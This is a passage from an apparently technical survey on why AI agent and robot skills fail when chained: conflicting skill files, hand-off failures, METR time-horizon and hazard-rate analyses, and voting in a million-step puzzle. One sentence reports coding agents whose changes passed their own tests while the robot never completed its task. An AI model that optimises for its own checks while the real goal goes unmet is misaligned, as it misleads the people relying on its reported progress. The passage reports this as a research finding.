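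They distinguish hard conflicts, where two instructions require incompatible actions, from soft conflicts, where the instructions are in tension, such as "write concise code" and "add extensive comments". Files can also be redundant, repeating the same requirement in different words.

To measure the effects, the researchers gave a model the same 164 programming problems throughout, along with skill files they had built to contain each type of interaction.

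| Skill files loaded | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A single skill | 82.3% |
| Several, with soft conflicts | 77.6% |
| Several, with redundancy | 75.8% |
| Several, with hard conflicts | 71.6% |
| Several, with all three | 63.1% |

The loss from redundancy is the hardest to reconcile with an action model. Adding an operator to a STRIPS library gives the planner more to search through, but it does not change what the other operators do. Here, adding a second file made the agent worse at work it could already do, although the file contained no contradiction. Even the pouring skill in the kitchen example left the robot's other skills unchanged.

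The number of instructions mattered even more. With four unmerged skill files loaded, success fell from 70.6% to 27.9% as the total number of instructions rose from 20 to 140. When Huang and colleagues merged the files beforehand, success fell only from 82.5% to 70.8%.

The merging program, SkillFusion, uses a language model to split each skill file into single instructions and record when each one applies. It then looks for pairs of instructions that may interact and resolves them according to the type of interaction. For example, one spreadsheet skill recommends the openpyxl library for editing formulas and formatting, while another says to audit workbooks using only Python's standard library. The agent can follow both if the merged file says "use openpyxl for editing and the standard library for auditing". When two instructions are incompatible, the program sets a priority, and when they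 repeat each other, it keeps the more specific one.

Outright contradictions were rare in skill files written for actual use. Among five public spreadsheet skills, the program examined 1,800 pairs of instructions and classified 3 as hard conflicts, 190 as soft conflicts and 10 as redundant. It found three hard conflicts among five web-browsing skills and one among five software-engineering skills. These counts are the program's own classifications, and it misses some conflicts. In a separate check against human labels, it found 50 of 60 incompatible pairs.

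Merging helped correspondingly less with these public files. On benchmarks for spreadsheets, web browsing and software engineering, agents with SkillFusion's merged files had success rates 4 to 5 points higher than agents whose files a language model had rewritten, criticised and revised. Simply joining the spreadsheet files gave worse results than using no skill files. The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, so the losses may be smaller for the strongest current agents.

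Recording when an instruction applies is much like writing a precondition. For example, "Use only the standard library" is a sound rule for auditing but harmful for editing. When Huang and colleagues removed the step that puts these conditions into a standard form, success on the programming problems fell from 79.9% to 76.8%, the largest drop from removing any single part of the program.

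## Robot skills that work alone and fail in sequence

A robot changes its surroundings as it works, even when every skill succeeds, unlike an agent on the static pages of CompWoB+. Suppose the kitchen robot learned PickUpCup in a kitchen where the drawer was always closed. To put the cup away, it now runs OpenDrawer first. The drawer opens, the cup is still on the table and the hand is empty, so every precondition of PickUpCup holds. But the camera image now shows an open drawer, which never appeared in training, and the arm stops short of the cup.

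This is a hand-off failure, in which one skill reaches its goal but ends in a state from which the next skill doesn't work. *LodeStar* (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a final state outside the range that the next skill can handle. In the terms of the feasibility theorem, the image of OpenDrawer does not lie inside the initiation set of PickUpCup.

### Familiar and inherited starts

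CALVIN is a simulated tabletop with blocks, a drawer and a sliding door, where a robot receives five instructions one after another. *Long-VLA* (2025) reports how often a robot policy called MDT completed every instruction up to each point in the sequence. The second row below divides each figure by the one before it to give the success rate on each instruction among the runs that reached it.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
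|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that completed this many subtasks | 93.3% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 60.9% | 51.1% |
| Success on this subtask, if reached | 93.3% | 88.3% | 87.3% | 84.7% | 83.9% |

If every subtask succeeded as often as the first, 71% of runs would complete all five. To rule out the possibility that the decline occurs because harder subtasks tend to come later, the researchers ran the same subtasks both from familiar starting states and as part of a continuous sequence. Individual subtasks succeeded less often in the sequence, which they attribute to mismatched states, such as objects in unfamiliar positions.

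Their remedy splits each subtask into moving towards the object and interacting with it. While moving, the robot uses a fixed camera that shows the whole table. While interacting, it uses only the camera on its gripper, which shows little of what earlier subtasks have changed. Together with an object detector, this raised the average number of subtasks completed in a row from 4.11 to 4.81 in simulation, and from 1.4 to 2.8 on a real four-step cleaning task.

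In another test, the researchers waited until a real robot had finished one step, then moved the next object, changed the lighting and added distracting objects. The original policy's success rate fell by about half, while the modified policy still succeeded about 80% of the time. The modification makes an action model more accurate because the skill's success depends on fewer facts that the model leaves out.

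### A potato in the bowl

In *BOSS*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define this kind of mismatch in STRIPS terms. An operator for moving a bowl from a table to a cabinet has preconditions and effects about only the bowl, the table and the cabinet, so in the action model a potato in the bowl makes no difference. But a robot that practised with empty bowls may fail when the previous skill has put a potato in. They call this "observation space shift", a change in facts outside a skill's preconditions and effects that disrupts the skill anyway.

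They took 44 simulated single-skill tasks and changed one such fact in each, for instance by opening a drawer or adding an object. OpenVLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model (one that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements), did worse on 66% of the tasks, and on those its success rate fell by an average of 54%. Three smaller policies did worse on 50–68% of the tasks. Some of these drops must be due to chance, since even an unaffected skill would often score a little lower on a second test. But the drops became larger and more frequent when they changed two or three facts.

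More data of the same kind did not solve the problem. The team replayed the original demonstrations in 1,727 modified scenes and kept the replays that still worked, which gave nearly 30 times the original number of demonstrations. After training on them, one of the four policies improved slightly, and the other three did no better or got worse. The original movements had worked in all of these scenes, so a policy that ignored the change could have succeeded.

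### Restoring the scene one part at a time

Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), from the same group, then tested which changes cause the failures in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*. They used ten chains of three skills in simulated kitchens, such as opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting the bowl in the cabinet. Each skill was a separate small network trained on demonstrations. When started from familiar states, the skills succeeded 79% of the time on average, which would give about 49% for three in a row. In sequence, 88.5% of runs completed the first skill, 34.3% the first two and only 7.6% all three. These were the worst ten of twenty chains, selected because the original policies completed them at most 30% of the time. The average across all twenty was 28.6%.

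Whenever a skill stalled, the researchers used the simulator to move selected parts of the scene back to their training positions, then let the skill continue.

| What the simulator restored | Runs that completed all three skills |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| Robot arm | 13.2% |
| Arm and drawers | 21.2% |
| Arm and secondary objects | 26.8% |
| Everything | 51.8% |

The 9.8% comes from a different, smaller set of runs than the 7.6%. Secondary objects are those that earlier skills moved but the current skill doesn't handle. The object the current skill had to handle was typically within a centimetre of its usual place, so it was rarely the problem.

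Resetting the arm made little difference, but the simulator had already returned it to its home position at every hand-off, so the experiment doesn't show that a badly placed arm is harmless.

Restoring drawers added 8 percentage points to the arm-only result, and restoring secondary objects added about 14. If the two effects were additive, restoring both would give 35%. It gave 52%, so a skill often needs both restored.

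With everything restored, the skills succeeded almost as often in a chain as they did alone. In the main set of runs, the second skill succeeded in 75% of the runs that reached it and the third in 77%, compared with an average of 79% for skills tested alone. Without restoration, the second and third skills' rates were 39% and 22%.

An operator for putting a bowl on a plate would not normally list "drawer closed" as a precondition. Adding it would make the model more accurate about these policies, but the modeller would have to add similar preconditions for every other drawer and every loose object in the kitchen. The model would also need success rates for combinations of displaced objects, because their effects on success are not additive. A planner that treated these preconditions as strict requirements would reject most sequences, because nearly every skill displaces something.

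An open drawer can also block the arm, in which case a clear path is a reasonable precondition. Putting the drawer back both removes the obstacle and restores the familiar view, so this experiment can't separate their effects. The replayed demonstrations in *BOSS* suggest that an unfamiliar view alone can make a skill fail.

### Detect, restore, resume

A real robot can't teleport its furniture, so Wagh and colleagues built a system that does the repair with learned components.

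1. **Detect.** A small network estimates from the camera image how far the current skill has progressed. If the estimate stops rising, the system raises an alarm.
2. **Restore.** A separate policy returns the drawer to its original position. The team trained it by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 simulated states in which a skill had stalled.
3. **Resume.** The arm goes back to its home position and the skill starts again. The researchers had fine-tuned the skills on 581 demonstrations that began after such repairs, because the scene is never exactly as it was.

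The full system completed 26.5% of the chains, compared with 7.6% without the system and 12.9% when the robot only returned its arm and tried again. Restoration without the fine-tuning reached 17.5%, and fine-tuning without restoration reached 11.4%. More attempts alone were not enough. In a test from states left by earlier skills, eight tries in a row all failed. Using ten times as many demonstrations for the fine-tuning didn't help either.

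The policy can restore only drawers, and whether that helps depends on the next skill. Success rose from about zero to 27% and 29% on two chains where an open drawer hampered a skill that didn't involve drawers. On two chains where the later skill was itself a drawer operation, success fell from 32% to 21% and from 25% to 10%. In the cup-and-drawer plan, the repair would close the drawer that PutCupInDrawer needs open. To avoid this, the system would have to distinguish side effects from preconditions of later steps. An action model contains that information, so the system needs the model to determine when to use restoration, even though the repair itself happens outside the model.

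The evidence from a real robot arm is weak. Restoration rescued 3 of 21 failed attempts, compared with none of 19 without it, and the detector was not clearly better than chance.

### Is the next skill ready to start?

In *BOSS* and in the chains above, the order of the skills was fixed. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated household tasks in which an agent chooses the next skill and decides when the current one is finished. The skills are versions of π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, fine-tuned for actions such as moving to an object, picking it up or opening a door. At regular intervals, a vision-language model checks images from the head and wrist cameras to assess whether the skill has achieved its goal. The agent then moves on to the next skill, tries again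 or makes a new plan.

When the skills started from states taken from human demonstrations, picking up succeeded in 28 of 29 tests, opening a door in 7 of 7, and moving to an object in 27 of 35. But in a round of ten household tasks, the robot completed only one, turning on a radio.

A robot can fail most whole tasks even without hand-off failures. In separate tests, the skills succeeded 90 times out of 104, or 87%, and the tasks need 4 to 26 steps. If all steps were equally hard, the product rule would predict only about two solved tasks in ten. Partial progress is better evidence of hand-off failures. At 87% per step, the robot would complete about 45% of the steps before its first failure. Over three rounds it completed only 19.5%, even though the agent could retry.

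Sometimes the agent moved on to the next skill too early. A robot told to go to a can might stop as soon as it saw the can across the room, and then have to grasp it from out of reach. Rui and colleagues compared two rules for when a move is finished. One required the robot to reach the right area, and the other required it to be within arm's reach of the object. With the stricter rule, the robot made 25 more attempts at moving and solved one task instead of none. In that task, it had to move closer to a radio before it could press the switch.

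However, most failures had other causes. Of the 130 failed attempts under the stricter rule, 35 were moves that never got close enough, 37 involved an object that was out of view or the wrong one, and 58 were execution failures, such as a grasp that didn't hold. These labels come from the vision-language model. Human reviewers confirmed 20 of the 21 failures they checked, but they did not confirm the causes.

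Rui and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a general version of the stricter rule. The agent would move on only if the current skill has achieved its goal and the next skill is ready to start. An object would have to be visible and within grasping range before the robot picked it up. Before putting an object in a container, the robot would have to be holding it, with the container in reach and its opening accessible. These are STRIPS preconditions with reachability made explicit, so they would make the action model more accurate. But they would not detect a problem when an open drawer merely looks unfamiliar.

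Some failures in a sequence have causes other than the hand-off. In the test where a robot had to put a tea bag in a box and then close the box, *APT* classifies all 20 of π0.5's failures as misunderstandings of the instruction. In 12 the robot pursued the wrong task, and in 8 it pursued the right task but misidentified something in it.

A step often fails because of an error in an earlier one. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, had coding agents spend 123 rounds improving a robot's skills so that it could put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. If the arm stops short and the log records only that the gripper touched nothing, an agent will improve the grasp instead of the approach. Nearly all accepted changes were to perception, the first step of every task, because runs rarely got far enough to test the later skills. Many changes passed their own tests,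 but the robot never completed the fridge task.

### Training skills to fit together

Developers can train each skill from a wider range of starting states instead of repairing the scene. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, tested this on 19 simulated tasks, each joining two familiar skills that never appeared in sequence during training. In the tests, the program gave the robot the right instruction at the right moment, so the robot only had to carry it out.

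| Method | Both skills completed in order | Second skill, if the first succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| Training from randomly altered starts | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Robot returned to its standard pose between skills | 9.5% | 29.8% |
| Training from other skills' late states | 18.2% | 39.9% |

For the last method, the team collected states from near the end of successful single-skill demonstrations and kept those from which another skill was still possible. They then trained each skill partly from these states. This required no demonstrations of combined tasks. Random variation helped much less, so the choice of starting states matters.

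Resetting the robot between skills made a large difference here, unlike in Wagh and colleagues' experiment, where the arm always started each skill from its home position. Hand-offs explain only part of the low totals, since the figures imply that the original policy completed even the first skill in only about 35% of runs. On a real robot, the new training raised average progress through tasks of two to five steps only from 75% to 80%, with five runs per task.

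Zhang and colleagues also tried training a model on whole sequences. The model mostly learned particular sequences, succeeding on 40% of the combinations it was trained on, 15% of those that partly overlapped with them and 4.4% of entirely new ones.

Training in more varied scenes makes the action model more accurate by enlarging each skill's initiation set. If PickUpCup works with the drawer open or closed, the operator can omit the drawer and still be accurate. But the number of possible scenes grows quickly with the number of objects and skills, and *BOSS* shows that a policy may not learn to ignore a change even after seeing many examples of it.

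Developers can also train a skill to end where the next one can begin. Wan and colleagues describe earlier methods that reward a skill for doing so. Their own system, LodeStar, varies the starting and final states of each skill in simulation and adds learned movements between skills. On three real tasks with a multi-fingered hand, such as watering a plant with a spray bottle, its success rate averaged 25 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods.

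This approach also makes the action model more accurate, because a skill with more predictable final states has a smaller image. But a skill cannot avoid the changes it is meant to make. Yang, Zhao and colleagues point out that the robot could make the bowl look familiar again by taking the potato out, but that would undo the previous step.

### Policies that predict their own effects

*Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (Quartey, Castro and colleagues, 2026) connects trained policies directly to an action model. Its policies, called Predicate-Action Skills (PACTS), generate a short sequence of movements and predict which symbolic facts will be true after each one. For example, a policy might predict with 90% confidence that "door open" will be true four steps from now. The system treats any fact predicted with more than 50% confidence as true and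 passes the result to a standard planner that uses hand-written PDDL operators. If an expected effect doesn't appear, or an earlier one disappears, the planner makes a new plan.

In one simulated run, a robot had to open a barrier and then push a block into position. The experimenters closed the barrier while the robot was pushing. The system detected this, opened the barrier again and finished the task. On a real robot, the researchers trained separate skills for packing four coloured cubes and had the planner combine them to pack only some of the cubes. They report no success rate for these combined runs, so the results show only that the method can work.

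Predicting facts along with movements made the fact predictions more accurate. In the block-pushing task, the best version predicted the facts correctly 93.8% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a separate predictor trained alongside an ordinary policy. On two more realistic kitchen tasks, the joint policies were sometimes better and sometimes worse.

PACTS keeps the planner's record of the current state accurate, much as Shakey's monitor did, but it doesn't change the operators. It is therefore best suited to failures in which a skill misses its intended effect or something undoes that effect. In a hand-off failure, however, the skill achieves all its listed effects. If the forecast correctly includes "drawer open" and "cup on table", the planner will still choose PickUpCup, and the arm will still stop short. Detecting this failure would require another predicate, such as one for whether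 PickUpCup will work from here.

### Results from late 2026

Recent systems combine familiar skills much better on some tests. RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, includes tasks that combine skills in ways absent from the robot model's pretraining. The older model π0 succeeds on 34.6% of single-skill tasks but only 1.1% of these new combinations. *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) reports 71.3% success on the new combinations, compared with 40.1% for the best competing method. The robot model stayed frozen, so the improvement came from the surrounding software that organises the skills. A robot can therefore become much better at long tasks while its individual skills remain as sensitive to their starting states as before.

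Real robots have also made progress, from a lower starting point. *RoboCoach* (2026) recombined trained skills into four sequences it had not practised and tried each one 20 times. Success ranged from 15%, for pressing a button and pulling a lamp cord, to 65%, for setting a table and making tea. A single model trained on all the skills failed every time. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a robot tidied a desk in 14 continuous stages without disturbing the things it had already put away. But this was one demonstration after training for that job, so it doesn't show how often the robot would succeed or whether its skills would work in new combinations.

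*MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven trained robot policies on familiar tasks and on new combinations of familiar subtasks. The best policy, π0.5, fell from 62.8% on familiar tasks to 46.7% on new combinations with one arm, and from 68.7% to 37.5% with two. Part of this drop may reflect longer tasks, since some of the new combinations had two steps. *MESA* also tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a general language model that controlled the two-armed robot through tool calls without training on the benchmark. It was weaker than π0.5 on familiar tasks, at 41.2%, but nearly matched it on the new combinations, at 34.7%.

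## Long tasks: does success equal the product of the steps?

The pages in CompWoB+ have at most eight components, and most of the robot chains have three to five skills, but many software tasks take hundreds of steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the product rule predicts 92% success over eight steps and 0.7% over five hundred. But most long tasks have no list of steps, so researchers usually measure a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it.

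### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the best-known measure of this kind. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

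P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, though the agent itself may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. The parameter β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success probability of one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The best model in the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

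The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. In the LessWrong forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

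### A constant risk per minute

A 50% horizon doesn't show how long a task can be if the agent has to succeed 80% or 99% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work this out. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. If the rate has the same value λ for every minute of human work, then

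P(success on a task of length t) = e^(−λt)

If every minute of a task is equally risky, the product rule applies to minutes as it does to steps. The chance of completing an hour's work is the chance of completing the first 20 minutes times the chance of completing the other 40, and dividing the hour differently gives the same result. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Its 50% horizon is therefore a half-life, because the chance of success halves each time the task grows by that length.

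The 80% horizon follows from the half-life. If T₅₀ and T₈₀ are the two horizons, then e^(−λT₅₀) = 0.5 and e^(−λT₈₀) = 0.8. Taking logarithms and dividing removes λ:

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of completing all three. The 99% horizon should likewise be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours would then have an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes.

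METR's published horizons show a wider gap. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments, gives METR's figures for two later models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant hazard | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 3.9 times |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 30 min | 4.6 times |
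| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 44 min | 5.5 times |

In 2025 Ord considered the first row close enough, given the noise in the data. But later models also have gaps wider than the predicted 3.1 times. In Ruiqi Zhao's fits to ten stronger models, the gap ranges from about 4 times for Gemini 3 Pro to nearly 10 times for Claude Opus 4.6.

The human results fit a constant hazard less well. People completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those that take twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would give 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, the figure for four half-lives.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, but also that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

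### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

P(success on a task of length t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape κ determines how the hazard changes. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine that wears out, and if κ is below 1, the hazard falls. Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

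With a shape of 0.6, an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks completes 35% of its two-hour tasks, compared with the 25% that a constant hazard implies. It completes 63% of its half-hour tasks, compared with 71% under a constant hazard. Over the two or more years that the data cover, better models had a lower hazard throughout, but the shape barely changed.

These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Ord was persuaded because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

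METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the new Weibull curve, and the two are nearly the same in the middle. But according to Ord, the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can do with 99% reliability, is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

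How much the curves disagree depends on how they are fitted. If both pass through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two published horizons, the 99% horizon is 38 seconds on METR's curve and 21 seconds on the Weibull curve. A constant hazard gives 51 seconds. Estimating such short horizons directly would take a great many runs on very easy tasks, because the agent would fail only about once in a hundred runs.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and an illusion

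If the hazard fell during a task, an agent's later steps would be more reliable than tests of its early steps suggest, which would count against the product rule. But METR's curve compares different tasks, each at a single length. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such a curve cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task.

Suppose, for example, that half of the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a constant hazard on each kind, with a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones.

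| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent risk per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91.7% | 50.0% | 70.9% | 29% |
| 2 hours | 84.1% | 25.0% | 54.5% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 70.7% | 6.3% | 38.5% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 50.0% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 10% |
| 16 hours | 25.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 8% |

The last column shows the chance of failing in each hour since the row above, calculated from the averages alone. It falls from 29% to 8%, even though the agent's risk per hour stays constant within each task. Hard tasks account for many of the successes at one hour and almost none at eight, so the average increasingly reflects the easy tasks.

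The mixture also reproduces the 3.9-fold gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons. Its average success is 50% at about 2.4 hours and 80% at about 37 minutes. An agent could therefore follow the product rule exactly on every task and still have an 80% horizon shorter than a third of its 50% horizon.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao shows that whenever a curve of METR's type has a gap of four times or more, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly that curve, and so does some mixture of tasks with rising hazards. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but a Weibull fit to the results gave a shape of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that Ord had found persuasive.

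The average curve is also less useful for forecasting than knowing whether a task is easy or hard. In the example, the agent's 80% horizon is about 2.6 hours on easy tasks and 19 minutes on hard ones, while the average curve gives 37 minutes.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs provide information that the curve lacks. In the example, the agent completes a randomly chosen two-hour task twice in a row with probability (0.841² + 0.25²) / 2 = 38.5%. This equals its average success rate on four-hour tasks because, at a constant hazard, doing two hours' work twice carries the same risk as doing four hours' work once.

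If the hazard rises within a task, the third and fourth hours are riskier than the first two. Two runs of a two-hour task are then safer than one four-hour task, and match a single task of less than four hours. If the hazard falls, they match a task of more than four hours. Zhao's method finds the length at which the agent completes a task once as often as it completes the shorter one twice. If the hazard on each task follows a Weibull curve with shape k, then

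P(two successes on a task of length t) = P(one success on a task of length 2^(1/k) × t)

The shape k here describes the hazard within a task, whereas Hamilton's κ describes the curve across tasks.

Zhao applied the method to the individual runs in two published METR datasets, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228, which METR (2026) released in January. No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. This removes the evidence for a falling hazard but doesn't rule one out.

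For the five strongest models in the older dataset, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals included only rising hazards. Completing a task twice was about as difficult for these models as completing one task 18–35% longer, whereas at a constant hazard it would be as difficult as completing one 100% longer. The newer dataset gave less consistent results. In the main analysis, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals that included only rising hazards. But none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, or only tasks for which METR had estimated the time.

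A rising hazard might mean that errors build up as an agent works, but the runs fit equally well with the simpler explanation that an agent either can do a task or can't. In the extreme case, where an agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, it is as likely to complete the task twice as once. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found a strong tendency in this direction in the same data. According to Zhao's summary of the results, an agent's runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly on office work, completing nearly half of its tasks on all 20 attempts.

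### What the repeated runs assume

Zhao's conclusions depend on several assumptions, which the data cannot confirm.

- Runs of the same task must be independent apart from the task's difficulty. If a server fault spoils several runs at once, their results agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and the hazard seems to rise. Zhao therefore also compared only runs from different batches, at least an hour apart, but this doesn't remove causes that batches share.
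- The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. If METR's long tasks are harder per minute than its short ones, the comparison between lengths is distorted.
- METR must not have rerun tasks selectively. Rerunning long tasks more often when they are hard, for example, would bias the estimate.
- METR's curve must have the right overall shape. Zhao also tried the analysis without this assumption, but the resulting intervals were too wide to be informative.

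Interpreting the result as a change *within* a task also requires assuming that a task that takes a person two hours is like the first two hours of a longer task. METR's data can't be used to check this, because they contain each task at only one length. The two could differ, since fixing a small bug is a complete task, while the first two hours of building a database may be spent reading documentation. Without this assumption, a k above 1 means only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

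Nguyen and Fithian's main result gives reason to doubt that human minutes measure difficulty uniformly. They used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for the models. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but increased steadily outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An 80% horizon that falls in this 2-to-30-minute range is also hard to estimate precisely, because a small change in success there corresponds to a large change in length.

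Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths, running each version repeatedly, and sometimes inserting errors on purpose. This would separate differences between tasks from changes within a single task.

### A million steps without an error

The product rule is much easier to test when researchers control the steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

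In earlier experiments, language models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves, and almost always failed with more. Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for each move. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. The model returned the next move and the new position, and a program passed both to the next call.

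The team first estimated the error rate per move by testing a random sample of positions from the solution. The rate stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. For answers of normal length, it was around one in a thousand. That error rate would be good on most tests, but the product rule then gives a probability of 0.999^1,048,575 for solving the whole puzzle, a number with more than 450 zeros after the decimal point.

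To reduce the error rate, the system collected several answers for each move and accepted one only when it was ahead of every other by three votes. It also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, both of which were signs of a confused response. If each answer is correct with probability p, and all the wrong answers are identical (the worst case), a lead of k votes picks the correct move with probability

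pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a billion. Multiplying the success probabilities of all the moves gives a 99.9% chance of solving the puzzle. With p = 0.99, a lead of three gives a 34% chance, but a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs few extra votes.

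Voting depends on small steps. When one call produces many moves, two calls rarely give the same correct sequence, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error. A single success cannot confirm a predicted success rate of 95% or 99%, but the number of undecided moves also fell with each round of voting at the exponential rate the theory predicts.

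Two features of the experiment make the product rule work here. The position of the disks is the complete state, so how the system reached it cannot affect the next move. The tester also knows every position on the correct path in advance, so they can sample from exactly the states that the run will visit. In the kitchen, by contrast, the tester opened the drawer fully by hand, while the robot sometimes left it half open.

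Some moves were harder than others. If all had been equally easy, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the puzzle. This happened far more often when very long answers were allowed and badly formatted ones were repaired. Discarding those answers made these double errors rarer, but one move still took 18 rounds. The product rule allows for steps of different difficulty, provided that the tester measures them all. Voting has a stricter requirement. The right answer must be more likely than any wrong one on every move, and a random sample of moves can easily miss a single move where it isn't.

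### When a model sees its own mistakes

Most agents do keep their history in view. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects simple, repetitive work. Language models were given a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn, the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the knowledge needed, so the model only had to carry out the steps. Even models that were almost perfect on the first turn became less accurate as the number of turns grew.

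To find out why, the researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with versions in which a chosen share of the answers were wrong, then measured accuracy on a later turn. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another. Accuracy also declined somewhat when the record contained no errors, so the length of the text had a separate effect.

Of these two effects, only length matters for the product rule on a task where any error is fatal, such as the Towers of Hanoi with no way to undo a move. The rule uses each step's success rate *given that every earlier step succeeded*, and in those runs the record contains no errors. A tester who measures step 100 in a fresh conversation will still overestimate its success rate, because during the task the agent will reach it with 99 earlier steps in view.

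When an agent can recover from errors, the effect of those errors on later attempts matters. If each step has a 95% chance of success and allows one retry with the same chance, the agent completes ten steps nearly 98% of the time. If seeing the failed attempt lowers the retry's chance of success to 70%, each step succeeds 98.5% of the time and all ten succeed 86% of the time. A model of the agent that records only the state of the world would not capture this difference, since the failed attempt may have changed nothing except the text the agent reads.

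Larger models still tended to repeat mistakes, but letting models reason before each answer largely removed this tendency. Nearly all of today's strongest agents reason this way, so the results don't imply that these agents also become less accurate after an error.

Meyerson and colleagues avoided both effects by starting every move with a fresh prompt. This works only if a short description of the current state contains everything the next step needs, and they leave open which important tasks can be divided that way. The position of 20 disks fits on a few lines, but the next step in a software project may depend on why the team rejected an earlier design, which the current code may not record.

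## Learning a symbolic model of an agent from its behaviour

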